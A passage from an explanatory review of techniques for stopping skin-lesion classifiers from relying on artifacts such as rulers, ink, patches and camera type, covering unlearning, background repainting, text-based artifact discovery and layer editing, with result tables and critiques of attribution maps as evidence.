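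| Gradient reversal | 99.1% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 87.4% |
| Confusion loss | 99.8% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Both combined | 99.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The best method for rulers removed about three quarters of the damage, and the best for ink removed about 60%. The paired images make this good evidence that unlearning works. But a different method did best in each experiment, so a developer couldn't know in advance which to choose. A count of false alarms at a fixed cut-off would also have been useful, since the AUC may not reflect them.

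The exaggerated training data also make it hard to predict how much an ordinary classifier would benefit. A classifier that relies only slightly on rulers has less to gain, and trying to remove that reliance could still damage useful features.

#### Unlearning the camera

The same approach can target differences between cameras, which attribution maps can hardly show. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used image dimensions as a stand-in for the camera, as ISIC advised, and trained networks to discard information about which of eight size groups an image belonged to. This time they used the ISIC images without exaggerating any shortcut.

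They tested five architectures on dermoscopy images and ordinary (clinical) photographs from the Atlas, clinical photographs from the Asan collection, and both kinds of image from MClass, a benchmark also used to test dermatologists. The table gives the AUCs before unlearning. The last column counts the test sets on which confusion loss improved the result.

| Architecture | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopy | MClass, clinical | Improved by unlearning |
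|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 75.7% | 56.5% | 47.7% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 0 of 5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 81.9% | 61.6% | 76.8% | 85.3% | 74.4% | 4 of 5 |
| DenseNet | 77.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 69.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Inception v3 | 76.2% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 78.4% | 60.5% | 4 of 5 |

All five models did poorly on the Atlas's clinical photographs, and EfficientNet-B3 did slightly worse than guessing on Asan, as might be expected of models trained on dermoscopy images. ResNeXt-101 had the highest AUC on three datasets and ResNet-101 on the other two.

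Unlearning the device helped in 18 of the 25 comparisons. ResNeXt-101's AUC on Asan rose from 76.8% to 85.7%, but ResNet-101 got worse on every set. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs for these tests, and each MClass set has only 20 melanomas, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. An improvement on new images doesn't prove that the network had been using device information. Removing that information from the features might have helped for another reason, such as preventing the network from memorising training images.

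#### Can a network unlearn seven artifacts at once?

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues attached seven detectors to one network, for dark corners, hair, gel edges, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches, and reversed the gradients of all seven. They considered using Grad-CAM to see which features the networks used, but found the maps too coarse.

The networks were trained and tested on "trap sets", which strengthen the links between artifacts and diagnoses in the training images and reverse them in the test images. For example, if rulers appeared mostly with melanoma in training, they would appear mostly with benign lesions in the test. A network that relied on artifacts would then rank benign lesions as more likely to be melanoma than actual melanomas.

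| ResNet-18 trained on the trap set | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopy | AUC, Atlas clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Background replaced with an average image | 62.4% | 70.5% | Not tested |
| Seven artifacts unlearned | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

Unlearning improved all three results, but on the trap test it only raised the network from worse than chance to about chance. Replacing the background worked better on that test, even though it can't remove hair or gel from the lesion. More training images, deeper detectors or a different layer didn't help. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time were not ready to solve the problem.

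Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei replied that the earlier study had never tested the seven detectors one at a time, and that some might have harmed the whole network or interfered with the others. Their own results give this some support, because a detector for the device generally worked better alone than combined with one for ink or rulers.

However, the unlearning study also used an easier test. Its networks had to unlearn only one artifact, which appeared equally often with melanomas and naevi in the test images. In the trap test, any remaining reliance on an artifact pushed the ranking in the wrong direction. The two studies are compatible if unlearning can weaken one strong, well-labelled shortcut but can't yet deal with several together, as they occur in real skin images.

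### Changing the training images

CAMEO, a method by Attia and Mukherjee, combines two attribution maps, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, to decide which part of an image to repaint. It keeps the area with the highest values and replaces everything around it with synthetic skin in a randomly chosen tone. The classifier then trains on both the original and repainted images. Because the same lesion appears on different skin, the background becomes a less reliable clue to the diagnosis.

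CAMEO can fail if the classifier relies on a ruler, because the map may highlight the ruler, and CAMEO would then keep the ruler and repaint the lesion. Attia and Mukherjee therefore set the maps to zero in the upper right of every image, where rulers often appear in HAM10000. They also add noise too faint for people to see and check whether the map changes. It changed substantially for about a quarter of the images. They still use these images for training, but with two repainted versions instead of one and a wider range of skin tones.

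The ordinary classifier and CAMEO were both EfficientNet-B4 models trained on 774 melanoma and 774 other images from HAM10000. When 150 test lesions were placed on six synthetic backgrounds, changing the background reversed the ordinary classifier's diagnosis in 19.8% of cases and CAMEO's in 5.4%. In a larger test with five training runs of each, new backgrounds reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points and CAMEO's by 2.1. Accuracy on the original images stayed about the same.

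#### Did the maps help?

The maps may have contributed little to this improvement. In one control, the researchers used random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones. Accuracy on the swapped images was 81.6%, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO, so realistic tones were unnecessary. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the benefit comes from varying the background and depends little on how the software finds the lesion.

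They haven't tested that last part directly, but it is plausible because the maps located lesions rather poorly. Their overlap with the true outlines averaged 0.43 out of 1, while separating dark pixels from light ones gave 0.55. Repeating the experiment with those simpler outlines could settle the question.

Gradient reversal did not help in this study. A network trained with it to discard information about the brightness of the image's border scored 73.4% on the swapped images, about the same as the 74.5% average for the classifier trained without it.

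Repainting can also create a new shortcut. An earlier version of CAMEO filled the background with one flat colour, and its accuracy fell from 78.7% on the original images to 56.4% on the swapped ones.

#### Finding patches by description

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) looks for artifacts using text descriptions instead of maps. One model writes short descriptions of each image. A second model scores how well each description fits its own image compared with other images, and the first model learns to write descriptions that score higher. The first model learned from photographs of plants and animals, but on ISIC images it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being told about patches.

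The researchers grouped similar phrases and selected the ten groups that best identified a set of benign images known to contain patches. This step used existing labels, so finding and removing the shortcut was not fully automatic. They then removed the 6,463 training images that matched these groups and retrained a simple classifier on the fixed description scores.

To test the retraining, the researchers pasted patches into malignant images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. With the patches added, the original classifier called 74.9% of these images benign, and the retrained one called 59.9% benign. Retraining helped, but the classifier still missed most of the cancers when a patch was present.

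One reason may be that the filter missed some patches. About 95.5% of the images it flagged had a patch, and it found 83.4% of all patched images. If those rates apply to the training set, roughly 1,200 patched images remained. But Nauta and colleagues' result suggests that even a perfect filter might not have been enough.

### Editing a finished network

Retraining a network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to repair the trained network instead. Anders and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. One continues training with the artifact added to images of every class, so that the artifact no longer indicates any particular class. The other leaves the weights unchanged and adds a step inside the network that blocks the artifact's signal.

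Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, change the weights of selected layers. They start with pairs of images, one showing a coloured patch and the other showing the same picture with the patch covered by skin copied from elsewhere in it. The edited layer should give the same output for the image with the patch as the original layer gives for the clean one.

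Suppose a layer receives one number for the lesion and one for the patch, and gives them weights of 1 and −3. If the lesion value is 2, the output is 2 without a patch and −1 with a patch value of 1. The edit has to bring that −1 back to 2. Raising the lesion weight could do this, but it would change the output for every other image.

The method avoids this with the formula:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

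Here $W$ holds the layer's weights, $k^*$ is the layer's input for the patched image, and $C$ records how strong the inputs usually are, separately and together. $\Lambda$ sets the size of the change. If the lesion input is usually strong and the patch input usually weak, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the new weights are about 1.06 and −0.12. The layer now outputs 2 for the patched image. For a clean image it outputs 2.12, which is almost the same as before.

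Attribution helps the software choose which layer to edit, without anyone having to interpret a heatmap. The software calculates Integrated Gradients along a path from the patched image to the clean one to estimate which layer's edit would reduce the difference most. It repeats this after each round of editing, so it may change several layers.

The researchers tried this on an EfficientNet-B4 trained on ISIC, using ten hand-cleaned images. They compared accuracy on benign lesions with and without patches:

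| Method | Accuracy, all test images | Without patches | With patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on 10 cleaned images | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 points |
| Anders and colleagues' continued training, 20 cleaned images | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 points |
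| Editing only the last layer | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| Editing the layers chosen by attribution | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 points |

The edit nearly eliminated the advantage that patches gave, with almost no loss of performance on the other images. Changing only the last layer already reduced the difference to 4.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the editing itself rather than from choosing the layer by attribution. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 images in each group. If so, choosing the layer by attribution narrowed the gap by only about six more images.

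The last three columns cover only benign lesions, so the edited network still needs an insertion test with melanomas.

### Why a cleaner map is weak proof

Rieger and colleagues present Grad-CAM maps in which their retrained classifier gives less weight to patches. These maps are better evidence than maps made with contextual decomposition, the method used in their training penalty, but they don't establish that patches no longer affect the diagnosis. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be altered to produce almost any attribution map without changing its predictions. They conclude that a penalty in the loss can't guarantee a real correction.

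A gradient penalty can be 0 even when a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. Suppose a network adds 3 to the melanoma logit whenever a ruler is more than half visible, and nothing otherwise. In an ordinary photograph, with or without a ruler, slightly changing the ruler's visibility doesn't change the logit, so the penalty is 0.

CDEP doesn't use gradients, but it penalises only the part of the score that contextual decomposition assigns to the patch. Training could in principle move some of the patch's effect into the rest of the score, which the penalty doesn't cover.

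The maps can also get worse when the classifier improves. After CAMEO's training, the share of the Grad-CAM++ map that lay on the lesion fell from 55% to 44%, although changing the background now affected far fewer diagnoses. A developer who chose between the two classifiers by this measure would have picked the one that relied more on the background.

Paired images directly test whether a classifier depends on an artifact. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's images with and without ink would reveal a reliance on ink even if no saliency map highlighted it. But paired images test only the artifact that somebody thought to add, and a classifier corrected for that artifact may have learned a new shortcut, such as relying on traces of repainting. Images from new clinics can expose such problems without anyone identifying them first, provided the clinics' equipment and practices differ from those that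 produced the training images.

CAMEO's results show why both tests are needed. It did well when the researchers swapped backgrounds, but those backgrounds resembled the synthetic ones it was trained on. On 100 real ISIC images of dark skin, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the same network without repainting. A network trained on 6,998 original images, with no repainting, was right 82% of the time.
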